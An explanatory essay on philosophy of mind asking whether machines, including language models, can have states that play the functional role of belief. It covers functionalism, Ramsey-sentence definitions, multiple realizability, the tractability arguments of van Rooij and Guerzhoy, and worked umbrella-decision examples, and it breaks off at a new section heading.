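# Can machines reproduce the functional role of belief, and will AI copy human cognitive architecture?

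## What is the functional role of belief?

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude someone has toward a claim when they take it to be true. Most of what people believe is mundane, such as that they have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006)), and very little of it is in mind at any one moment. In everyday English, "I believe" can signal either religious conviction or a hedge, but the philosophical sense implies neither faith nor doubt. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, suspect that the double use in everyday English is one reason psychologists have often preferred words such as "attitude" and "expectation".

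A belief is an attitude toward a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A mind can also have other attitudes toward a proposition. A farmer may hope that it will rain, a cyclist may fear that it will, and a third person may believe that it will. These states have the same content, so something else must make one a belief and another a hope. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers have held that the difference lies in a state's functional role, which is its pattern of typical causes and effects.

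### The three parts of the role

Mandelbaum and Ballarini divide the role of belief into input conditions, internal conditions and output conditions. On the input side, beliefs typically arise from evidence and change with it. For example, someone who sees rain comes to believe that it is raining. Internally, a believer treats the proposition as true when reasoning about anything it bears on. Someone who believes that it is raining and that rain makes the path muddy therefore tends to form the belief that the path is muddy. On the output side, believers tend to do what would satisfy their desires if the belief were true, and to assert what they believe when they have no reason to hide it.

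Beliefs only typically have these causes and effects. A Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason never to say so, but still believed it. Some religious and political convictions, and some clinical delusions, hardly change in response to contrary evidence. Some philosophers therefore drop responsiveness to evidence from the definition of belief, while others keep it and classify these states as something other than belief. Still others think these states can respond to evidence, but that something else, such as the wish to protect one's self-image, masks this capacity.

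Suppose an agent, which could be a person or a machine, is deciding whether to take an umbrella when it goes out. It has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain, where a credence is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Getting wet would be a loss of 10, in units of whatever the agent cares about. Carrying the umbrella is a loss of 2 whether or not it rains, but it keeps the agent dry. Without the umbrella, the expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agent that picks the option with the lower expected loss therefore takes the umbrella. It would do the same at any credence above 0.2, because 0.2 × 10 = 2.

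Suppose the agent started with a credence of 0.5 and then saw a dark sky of a kind that appears on 70% of rainy mornings and 30% of dry ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises its credence to 0.7. The agent then hears a forecast of dry weather from a service that issues such forecasts before 10% of rainy days and 90% of dry ones. If the forecast and the sky are independent of each other given the weather, its credence drops to about 0.21. The agent still takes the umbrella, but only narrowly, because the expected loss from going without it is 2.06. If the clouds then thin in a way that happens on 30% of rainy mornings and 70% of dry ones, its credence falls to 0.1 and it leaves the umbrella at home.

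A change in desires can change what an agent does even when its belief stays the same. Suppose the agent's credence in rain is still 0.7, but it rather likes rain, so a soaking is a loss of only 1. Going without the umbrella now has an expected loss of 0.7, less than the loss of 2 from carrying it, so the agent leaves it behind. A further belief can have the same effect. If the agent still hates getting wet but thinks the umbrella is torn and useless, taking it has an expected loss of 9 (2 from carrying it and 7 from the soaking), while leaving it has an expected loss of only 7.

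Knowing the order of the agent's preferences isn't enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar case, with a 0.6 chance of rain and scores for how good each outcome is. If walking dry without an umbrella scores 10, staying dry with one scores 5 and getting wet scores 0, taking the umbrella has the higher expected score, 5 to 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected score, 4.4 to 4.

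This dependence on everything else in the mind was a large part of why logical behaviorism failed. Logical behaviorism held that statements about mental states are equivalent in meaning to statements about dispositions to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but takes neither coat nor umbrella because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief alone doesn't determine what he does. This also complicates any test of a machine. An observer who sees the agent pick up its umbrella can infer only that its credence in rain is above 0.2, and even that requires assuming the two costs and a sound umbrella. A better experiment would vary the cost of carrying the umbrella and note when the agent stops taking it. With a credence of 0.7 and a soaking that costs 10, the agent switches at 7.

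### Degrees of belief, and beliefs out of mind

One standard way to define credence is by betting. On this definition, a credence of 0.7 that it will rain is a willingness to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. Full belief, the plain yes-or-no attitude, is harder to define with a number. Ordinary speech doesn't settle whether someone with a credence of 0.7 believes that it will rain, and lotteries are a problem for the idea that full belief is just credence above some threshold. Someone with one ticket in a big fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet flatly believe that their son is at school with a credence well below 0.9999. If both attitudes are reasonable, people can be more confident of things they do not believe than of things they do. Philosophers still dispute whether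 belief and credence are two states or one and, if two, which is more basic. So even if a machine has a well-behaved set of probabilities, that may not settle whether it has full beliefs, meaning states it relies on as fixed points in its reasoning.

A second distinction is between occurrent and standing beliefs. The agent has believed all week that the umbrella is in the hall, but thinks about this only at the door. The belief is occurrent while it is active, and the rest of the time it is a standing belief, ready for use. Nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing ones, which is why descriptions of the functional role cover what a state would do as well as what it is doing.

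People also have tacit beliefs, which they may never have considered. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10, and so on without end. Nobody stores all of these beliefs separately. One common suggestion is that a person tacitly believes whatever they can quickly infer from what they do store. Quickness is a matter of degree, so on this account there is no sharp boundary between what a person believes and what they don't.

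### Role and realizer

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its role in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal makeup. Similarly, a hard drive can be plastic or steel and can use magnetism or lasers, but it is a hard drive because it takes in, stores and returns data for a computer. Functionalists treat belief the same way. The physical or computational state that fills the role in a given system is called the realizer of the role. In a person, the realizer of the belief that it will rain is presumably some state of the brain; in a simple robot, it might be a number in a memory register. Most functionalists accept that one role can have many different realizers, a thesis called multiple realizability.

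Defining belief and desire by their roles seems circular, because the role of each mentions the other. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, found a way to define them together. His method is to write down the generalizations that connect the states with the world and with each other, replace every mental word with a variable, and claim that some set of states fits the result. A toy version for the umbrella example is that there are states *x* and *y* such that dark clouds tend to produce *x*, a history of soakings tends to produce *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to produce umbrella-taking. Under this theory, a system with two states that fit the pattern has a belief about rain and a desire to stay dry. Almost anything could fit a theory this small, so a serious one needs many more generalizations. Functionalists disagree over whether to take them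 from common sense (analytic functionalism) or from scientific psychology (psychofunctionalism).

Functionalists also disagree about what the word "belief" names. Role functionalists hold that believing it will rain is being in some state or other that plays the rain-belief role. Realizer functionalists identify the belief with the state that plays that role in a given kind of creature. The realizer view makes it easier to explain how beliefs cause movements, since a brain state plainly can. Many functionalists still prefer the role view, because it allows creatures that are built differently to share literally the same belief.

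### Does it matter what is inside?

Functionalism leaves open how much inner structure the role demands. According to representationalism, believing a proposition requires an internal representation of it that the system uses in the right way. For example, a robot might store, in its machine code, a sentence meaning that water is H<sub>2</sub>O. When someone asks what water is made of, the robot retrieves the sentence, combines it with others and answers. Representationalists think human belief works broadly like that. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's well-known version, the stored representations are sentences in a language of thought, an inner code with its own grammar. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018) defend a theory of this kind in *Against dispositionalism*. They hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that empirical generalizations about how people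 acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are.

Schwitzgebel defends the opposing view, which he calls superficialism. His paper *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to act and react as extraverts do. Something in the brain causes that pattern, but the pattern is what makes the person an extravert. He argues that the same is true of believing. On purely behavioral versions of the view, an entity made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted exactly like someone who believes that, though he grants that no such entity is physically possible. In his own version, the "surface" includes not only behavior but also the inferences a believer tends to draw and the conscious experiences they tend to have, such as surprise when the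 belief turns out to be false. Other superficialists, including Daniel Dennett, care only whether attributing the belief captures a real pattern in what the system does.

The disagreement shows up in the case of a chess program whose many specific strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code contains that rule or anything from which the rule quickly follows. Few philosophers would say that an ordinary chess program believes it should get its queen out early, but a human mind could contain the same kind of pattern. A representationalist who counts the pattern as belief has moved much closer to superficialism, while one who doesn't has to explain why something that looks just like belief from the outside isn't belief.

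Schwitzgebel also thinks that representationalists assume too much about how minds work. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he presses them to specify which representations are supposed to play the causal role. Representationalists object that a scientific account of belief has to examine the underlying mechanism. He replies that such research yields a science of human or mammalian minds, and that a general account of belief, one that could apply to aliens or AI systems, should not depend on details of human construction. This reply is persuasive if we want to ask whether machines can have beliefs without assuming the answer. But inner structure could still be relevant, because a system may need some kind of structure to behave like a believer across a wide enough range of situations.

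### How a language model works

Most of the recent argument about machine belief concerns language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them, partly by mixing in information from other tokens in the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 such layers, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The numbers computed for a particular text are called activations, and they differ with every input. How each layer does its calculation depends on another set of numbers, the weights, which are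 set during training and stay the same from one text to the next. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Developers then train it further, on hundreds of thousands of instructions and answers and by other methods, so that it responds as a helpful assistant would. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a bare model of this sort has standing beliefs, they must be in the weights, since nothing else in it lasts from one conversation to the next.

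### Two separate questions

Whether a machine can have states that fill the role of belief is a separate question from whether AI will come to be organized like human minds, with similar memory stores, forms of representation and links between them. Two machines could both handle the umbrella problem correctly, however the sky, the umbrella or the consequences of getting wet change, without either working the way a person does. One might store an explicit probability of rain and multiply it by a number for how bad getting wet would be. The other might have no separate representation of rain and get the same results from the combined effect of millions of weights.

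Present systems already suggest that a machine could reproduce the functional role of belief without copying human cognitive architecture. Millière (2025) notes in *Transformers* that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was not directly inspired by cognitive science, even though its central mechanism has a psychological-sounding name, "attention". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their behavior well, which was not clearly true of early models. A skeptic could accept this evidence about prediction without granting that the models believe anything. According to the same paper, the finding also does not imply that the models form beliefs or respond to evidence by the mechanisms humans use.

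The two questions overlap on one issue, which is how much of the human design belongs in the definition of belief's functional role. If a belief has to be a stored sentence in a language of thought, then a machine without such sentences has no beliefs, however well it responds to its surroundings. If the right pattern of responses is enough, the machine's design matters only insofar as it supports that pattern.

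## Can a machine have states with that role, at least in principle?

Most functionalists think some machine could have states with the role of belief. They argue that this role is a pattern of causes and effects, and that such patterns don't depend on a particular material. In people, a physical process in the brain produces the pattern, and some other physical system could reproduce that process closely enough to produce the same pattern.

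This conclusion is about what would be possible with unlimited time, money and skill. It doesn't imply that any existing machine has such states, or that anyone knows how to build one. It also leaves open whether a state with that role would really be a belief. John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to dispute that it would.

The idea that thinking could run on different materials is older than functionalism. Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer, the Analytical Engine, was entirely mechanical. Brains and modern computers both use electricity, but Babbage's machine would have been a computer without it, so electricity can't be what matters. Hilary Putnam turned this idea into a theory of mind in papers of 1960 and 1967. He compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that follows a finite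 table of instructions. Each line of the table gives the machine's next state and output for a particular current state and input. In the 1967 version, the table gives only the probability of each result. A computer built from cogs and one built from electrical parts can follow the same table.

Putnam argued against the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. An octopus's brain is very different from a person's. If both can be in pain, the identity theorist has to find one kind of physical state that they share whenever they are in pain, and do the same for every other mental state that different species share. Putnam thought this very unlikely to succeed.

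In 1988 Putnam turned a similar argument against his own early theory. If creatures with different brains can share a belief, then presumably creatures with different programs can too, so a belief can't be identical to one particular state of one program. This makes it easier for a machine to have states with the role of belief, because it wouldn't need to run the human program.

### Defining a role without going in a circle

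Lewis's method of defining mental states together is easiest to show in full with a very small system, such as the drinks machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. The machine sells drinks for 10 cents and accepts nickels (5 cents) and dimes (10 cents). It has two states, and this table describes everything it does.

| | A nickel goes in | A dime goes in |
|---|---|---|
| State A | No drink; the machine moves to state B | A drink; the machine stays in state A |
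| State B | A drink; the machine moves to state A | A drink and a nickel in change; the machine moves to state A |

When the machine is in state A, a customer who puts in a nickel gets no drink, but the machine moves to state B. Another nickel then buys a drink.

State A is the state in which a nickel moves the machine to state B, and any similar account of state B will mention state A. Putting variables in place of both names gives the Ramsey sentence of the table:

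> There are states *x* and *y* such that a nickel in *x* yields no drink and moves the machine to *y*; a dime in *x* yields a drink and leaves the machine in *x*; a nickel in *y* yields a drink and moves the machine to *x*; and a dime in *y* yields a drink and a nickel and moves the machine to *x*.

This sentence mentions coins and drinks, but neither state A nor state B. If T(*x*, *y*) is short for everything after "such that", the definitions are:

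- A machine is in state A if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* [T(*x*, *y*) and the machine is in *x*].
- A machine is in state B if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* [T(*x*, *y*) and the machine is in *y*].

The definitions distinguish the two states, because a nickel buys a drink only in *y*. They don't specify what realizes each state. State B could be a lowered lever, a 1 in a memory chip, or even a chalk mark that a clerk hidden inside the machine makes after the first nickel.

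The drinks machine is in exactly one state at a time, and that state is its whole condition. Belief and desire need a richer theory because a person has many of them at once. A table of whole conditions for just 20 beliefs, each present or absent, would need 2<sup>20</sup> rows, more than a million, and no single row would represent the belief that it will rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most functionalists today prefer Lewis's method to Putnam's tables. A Ramsey sentence can describe states that occur together and jointly produce an effect.

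The sentence also has to cover beliefs about anything. One way to do this is to let the variables stand for relations between an agent and propositions. A fragment might read: there are relations *R* and *S* such that, for any propositions *p* and *q*, an agent with clear evidence for *p* tends to bear *R* to *p*; an agent that bears *R* to *p* and to "if *p*, then *q*" tends to bear *R* to *q*; and an agent that bears *S* to *p*, and *R* to "doing this would bring about *p*", tends to do it unless it conflicts with something the agent bears *S* to more strongly. *R* is then belief and *S* is desire. A full theory would have many more clauses. Lewis allowed that states that fit it nearly but not perfectly could still count.

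### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

A well-known thought experiment gives a reason to think that a machine could satisfy even a theory as rich as the true theory of human belief. It starts with a brain that already satisfies the theory. A surgeon replaces a single neuron with an electronic device that responds to every incoming signal with the same outgoing signals, at the same times, as the neuron would have. The neighboring neurons receive what they would have received anyway, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. The surgeon then replaces another neuron, and another. If no single replacement changes how the patient reasons or acts, then after the last neuron is gone the patient will still look at a dark sky, conclude that it will rain and reach for an umbrella. Whether the patient would still be conscious is a different question.

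The obvious objection is that neurons do more than send signals to their neighbors. They also release chemicals that spread through the tissue, grow new connections, and respond to hormones in the blood. The devices would have to reproduce whichever of these effects affect belief. Early in the process, they might have to release the right molecules, because the remaining neurons would still respond to them. Once no neurons were left, another kind of signal could replace the molecules.

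No device could match a neuron perfectly, and small errors might add up, so that the patient soon had different thoughts from the ones they would have had without surgery. But drinking a cup of coffee can also change what someone goes on to think, and most of a person's beliefs survive even though neurons die and connections change throughout life. The copy only has to preserve how the patient reasons, acts and responds to evidence, which seems much easier than preserving an exact sequence of neural events.

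The thought experiment is good support for the claim that a machine could have such states in principle, at least for anyone who accepts that the brain works by ordinary physical processes. It's much less informative about real AI, because the human brain has around 86 billion neurons, nobody can carry out the procedure, and the finished machine would be organized exactly like a human brain. We would need a separate argument for a machine with a different design.

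### Has multiple realization actually happened?

The argument so far needs only multiple realizability, the claim that different physical systems could share mental states. Philosophers still dispute multiple realization, the stronger claim that different systems actually do share them. McGrath and Russin (2024) report in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that even the leading critics of the idea, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, acknowledge that philosophers broadly agree on realizability.

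William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale challenged the usual examples of multiple realization in 1999. They argued that multiple realization seems obvious only because philosophers classify brain states by their exact physical and chemical makeup, which no neuroscientist does. Neuroscientists divide the brain into areas partly by function, and they identify the same areas in different individuals and species. By that standard, two animals that are both in pain may well be in the same brain state.

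McGrath and Russin reply that this strategy works only when all the examples are animals. An artificial neural network shares no anatomy with a brain, so one could say it contains a prefrontal cortex only by defining "prefrontal cortex" purely by what it does, such as planning and control. A prefrontal cortex could then be made of silicon, and the identity theorist would have saved the theory by turning brain states into functional states. This argument seems valid to me, but it counts against identity theory only if some network does share a psychological state with people.

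Bechtel and Mundale also argued from the practice of science. If mental states had many realizations, they said, studying the brain would be irrelevant to psychology, but neuroscience has taught psychologists a great deal about vision. McGrath and Russin agree about vision but deny that multiple realizations would make studying the brain irrelevant. People can play chess with carved pieces, icons on a screen or coconuts in the sand. An observer who didn't know the rules could still learn something from one set, because eight pieces of the same size and shape probably all move the same way. Similarly, a brain can provide clues to how minds work even if minds could run on something else.

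Polger and Shapiro set a stricter test in their 2016 book. The two systems must do the same job in relevantly different ways, and a difference in material alone isn't enough. A drinks machine with a brass lever and one with a steel lever would fail this test, while a lever and a memory chip might pass. If they are right, real cases may be rare, but the case for machine belief can still hold. A brain rebuilt neuron by neuron in silicon might well fail their test because it would work in the same way as the original, but it would still be a machine with states that play the role of belief.

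McGrath and Russin think the most plausible actual cases of multiple realization so far come from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They point to networks that recognize speech, music and objects, and to language models whose internal states researchers can use to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure. That structure also seems to affect the models' grammatical behavior. They concede that nobody has conclusively shown that a particular network realizes a particular human capacity. Because the examples concern perception and grammar, they are not instances of multiple realization of belief, though they make it more credible.

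### Content and causal role

A different objection is that a pattern of causes and effects leaves out what a belief is about. In *Functionalism, belief and content*, Engel (1984) argued that the ordinary notion of belief picks out both a state with propositional content, which can be true or false, and an internal state that helps explain what someone does. He thought most attempts to make belief scientifically respectable fail to reconcile the two, and he counted this among the most serious obstacles to artificial intelligence.

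Suppose two identical robots, one in Leeds and one in Porto, are in exactly the same internal state. Both register dark clouds and pick up their umbrellas. If it rains only in Leeds, only the first robot's state is accurate, so the two states must differ in content. On some theories of content, two attitudes can also concern the same proposition but have different effects on what a person says and does. For example, someone may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and deny that Samuel Clemens did, although both names refer to the same man.

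Functionalists can answer the robot case by defining the role to include things outside the robot. Weather in Leeds typically causes the state in one robot, and weather in Porto typically causes it in the other. The drawback is that an engineer couldn't tell what a state was about by examining the hardware alone. But two people with matching brains, one in Leeds and one in Porto, would raise the same problem, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the weather. Engel's worry is a reason to define the role carefully, but it doesn't show that only a brain can fill it.

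### Is human thought beyond computation?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that no computer could match the human mind. They start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that, for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a true arithmetical sentence that cannot be proved from the axioms. Lucas and Penrose claim that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and so has an ability that a computer working from those axioms lacks.

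The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that the sentence is true *if* the axioms are consistent, and a computer can prove that conditional too. To know that the sentence is true, the mathematician would have to know that the axioms are consistent. That would be hard to know for a set of axioms complicated enough to capture all of one person's mathematical reasoning, including the mistakes.

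Even if the argument worked, it would do little to rule out machine belief. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that cognition may be some kind of computational process, though not one a Turing machine could carry out. In that case, a machine that used the same physics as the brain could do what brains do. Most people also have beliefs without ever having thought about Gödel's theorem, so a machine that couldn't recognize the truth of a Gödel sentence might still believe that it's raining.

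### The problem of relevance

Jerry Fodor's objection, which is closer to everyday belief, is that almost any belief can turn out to bear on any other. Suppose an agent is about to take its umbrella when it remembers that the neighbor's dog is ill. The neighbor will therefore stay at home, so the agent can borrow her car and doesn't need the umbrella. Nothing about dogs marks them as relevant to umbrellas. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who works out why an opponent has stormed off and later uses the episode in a novel.

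An agent can't solve this by checking everything. A computer could check all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 beliefs, but sometimes three or four beliefs matter only in combination, and 1,000 beliefs have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible combinations, a number with 302 digits. A rule for skipping the irrelevant combinations would have to identify them first. Philosophers often call this the "frame problem", a name that originally referred to the narrower AI problem of how to tell a reasoning program what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact in the world.

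Language models handle part of this problem differently. Programmers of earlier systems tried to list what was relevant to what, but they could never finish the lists. A language model learns what is relevant during training. At each layer, a standard model compares each token with itself and every earlier token, then assigns weights that determine how much information to take from each. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one such operation involves 500,500 comparisons. Each layer builds on the results of earlier layers, so the model can combine several pieces of information without searching through every combination. A capable model can often follow a story like the one about the dog, even though nobody gave it a rule linking pets to umbrellas.

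This process doesn't guarantee that the model will find what matters. It also compares only the tokens in the current text, not what the model has stored in its weights. Telling a model in conversation that a familiar fact is false doesn't revise everything in the weights that depended on that fact. But people miss connections too, and often fail to notice that two of their beliefs conflict. Guerzhoy points out that Fodor's argument doesn't require humans to solve the exact problem every time, so it supports only a suspicion that human-level thought may be intractable. For its states to play the role of human beliefs, a machine would need to be about as good as people at judging what is relevant. Language models make that look more achievable than it did when Fodor wrote, but building them hasn't shown how people do it.

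### Possible, but feasible?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that human cognition is a form of computation and that a suitable program therefore exists, but they deny that machine learning could find it in a realistic amount of time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

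Their argument features an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has perfect data, can draw as many samples as she can process, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. She must find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If 4 out of 1,000 possible behaviors are appropriate in each situation, a program that chose at random would be right 0.4% of the time. For situations that take 100 bits to describe, a program that was right 0.41% of the time could be good enough. She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

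The proof that her task is intractable works by contradiction:

1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable.
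2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a tractable learning method. Run it on the samples as if they were situations and behaviors, and test the program it produces on new samples.
3. Repeat this enough times and keep the best program. If it clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
4. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance tractably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Dr. Ingenia has no such method.

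Like most results of this kind, this one assumes conjectures that are widely believed but unproven, such as P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look impressive but behaves differently from humans in an enormous number of situations. They extend this conclusion to capacities such as language and reasoning, which would include much of the role of belief.

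*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a reply since published in the same journal, argues that the proof concerns a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's. Her method needs to work on human behavior, but Step 2 applies it to arbitrary data, where it could fail even if it succeeds on human behavior. If her task is defined to require a method that works on any data a computer can efficiently generate, the proof is valid, but it then shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

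Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing human behavior in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. Human behavior, like photographs, has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves. A learning method that suits the structure may succeed where a method for arbitrary data could not.

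One might defend the proof by saying that people can carry out any algorithm by hand, so human behavior includes patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. The pattern may be easy to learn from data that include the written steps, and failure to learn it shows very little if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behavior is tractable, and that question is still open. But his objection does seem to defeat the theorem as a proof about human-like AI in particular.

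In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy argues from the fact that evolution, a physical process, produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them was intractable, then either an astronomically unlikely event took place or a conjecture such as P ≠ NP is false, and he finds it easier to doubt the conjecture. However, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* proves that fitting a set of simple decision rules to an environment is intractable in general, even if the rules evolved along with the environment. But that is again a result about a general class of problems, and evolution had to deal with only one world. Still, evolution had billions of years and vast populations, so its success is poor evidence that engineers can get the same result from recorded behavior within a few decades.

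## How closely must a machine match the human role to count as believing?

The answer depends on how much detail the description of belief's role includes. A coarse description might require only that a state responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs and works with desires to produce action. The agent with the umbrella meets that standard. A fine description would add psychologists' findings about human believers. For example, people often go on believing something after learning that someone invented the evidence for it. An agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly would give up the belief at once. If the description included this human habit, the agent would not count as a believer because it was too rational.

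### What each theory demands

Analytic functionalists and psychofunctionalists put different theories into the Ramsey sentence that defines belief, as Block explained in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Analytic functionalists use common-sense platitudes, such as that people who want to stay dry and think it is raining tend to take umbrellas. Lewis required only that most of the platitudes hold, because some are false. Since the platitudes must be common knowledge, they can mention only inputs and outputs that anyone could observe, such as nearby objects and body movements. Psychofunctionalists use a scientific theory of the mind, which can describe inputs and outputs as signals in neurons. On Block's account, both groups require inner states that affect one another in the right way, so outward behavior alone isn't enough.

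Superficialists drop that requirement. Dennett's version, interpretationism, starts from the ways people predict what something will do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* illustrates with three cases. We can predict a diver's path through the air from the laws of physics, and we can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill from knowing what a heart is for. But to predict that Heddy will board up her windows and stock up on food, it helps to know that she believes a hurricane may be coming. In this last method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and expect it to act rationally on them. On his view, a system has beliefs if this method captures its behavior simply and fairly accurately when the other methods would be very difficult to use. If two sets of beliefs fit the behavior equally well, there may be no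 fact about which set the system has.

Schwitzgebel's version, dispositionalism, requires a pattern of dispositions that holds across many situations. He imagines a nursing robot that leaves a patient's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while the robot is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the old drawer and tells anyone who asks that the pills are there. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks who moved them instead of holding out an empty hand to the patient. Schwitzgebel thinks full belief also involves conscious experience, so he would call a robot with no experience an in-between case at best. He uses the word "belief*" for the same pattern of dispositions, with or without consciousness, and expects that people will soon just say "belief".

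Schwitzgebel argues for this approach by asking why people care what others believe. Suppose "belief" applied only to creatures with our inner architecture, and "schmelief" to creatures with the same dispositions but a different architecture. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan schmelieves it. A friend buying either of them a birthday present needs to know only what they have in common. We would soon invent a word for what they share and use it nearly all the time, so Schwitzgebel concludes that "belief" already means this, or should. The argument is persuasive about everyday life but less so about science, because a neurologist who wants to know how a stroke would affect what Trina thinks has good reason to treat her and Jordan differently.

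### The same cases under each theory

Philosophers have used four imaginary or simple systems to test these theories: a thermostat, a chess computer, an alien called Rudolfo who behaves just like a person, and a machine that looks up everything it says. Some of the verdicts below appear in the literature, and the rest are what each theory seems to imply.

| Does it have beliefs? | Thermostat | Chess computer | Rudolfo | Lookup machine |
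|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | No | Yes, if it is sophisticated enough | Yes | Yes |
| Dispositionalism | No | Few, if any | Yes, if he is conscious | In between at best |
| Analytic functionalism | No | It fits the role only in part | Very probably | Disputed |
| Psychofunctionalism | No | No | It depends on what is inside him | No |

John McCarthy would have disagreed with the whole first column. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that a simple thermostat has beliefs, partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy gave it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gave it no other beliefs, not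 even about whether the heating is on.

McCarthy judged all the beliefs assigned to a machine together. A good assignment makes the beliefs as consistent as possible, has them change sensibly with observation, and explains the machine's behavior as an attempt to reach its goals. It also uses no more beliefs than it needs, which is why stones get none. Talking about beliefs helped him distinguish a false reading from a failed action when the upstairs of his house became too hot. The upstairs thermostat could have wrongly "believed" that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat could have wrongly "believed" that the water was too cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve, which kept the hot water flowing after a controller had "tried" to shut it off.

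But McCarthy conceded that anyone can understand a simple thermostat without describing it as having beliefs, and that is the usual reason for saying it has none. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that interpretationists like Dennett count a system as a believer only if attributing beliefs to it explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. Functionalists have another reason. The thermostat's "belief" that the room is too cold never combines with a different belief to produce a third, so it lacks the internal part of belief's role.

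A human opponent can't hope to follow a good chess computer's program through every position it considers. It's much easier to predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its queen and believes that nobody will give up a rook for a pawn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Belief*, Dennett accepts the unintuitive result that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer has beliefs. An analytic functionalist might hesitate to agree, because the computer can use its "belief" about the rook only to choose a move. It can't mention the belief to a friend or bet money on it. Lewis allowed a state to fit the role of belief imperfectly, but that leaves open how imperfect the fit can be.

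Rudolfo, an example from the same encyclopedia entry, arrives in a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. If a scan then showed that he had nothing resembling human memory, a psychofunctionalist would have to conclude that he never believed tax returns were due on April 15, even though he had filed his clients' returns on time for years. Dennett would still say that Rudolfo had beliefs. An analytic functionalist would say it depends on whether Rudolfo had inner states that roughly fit the platitudes, but would take his behavior as strong evidence that he did.

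### A machine that looks up every reply

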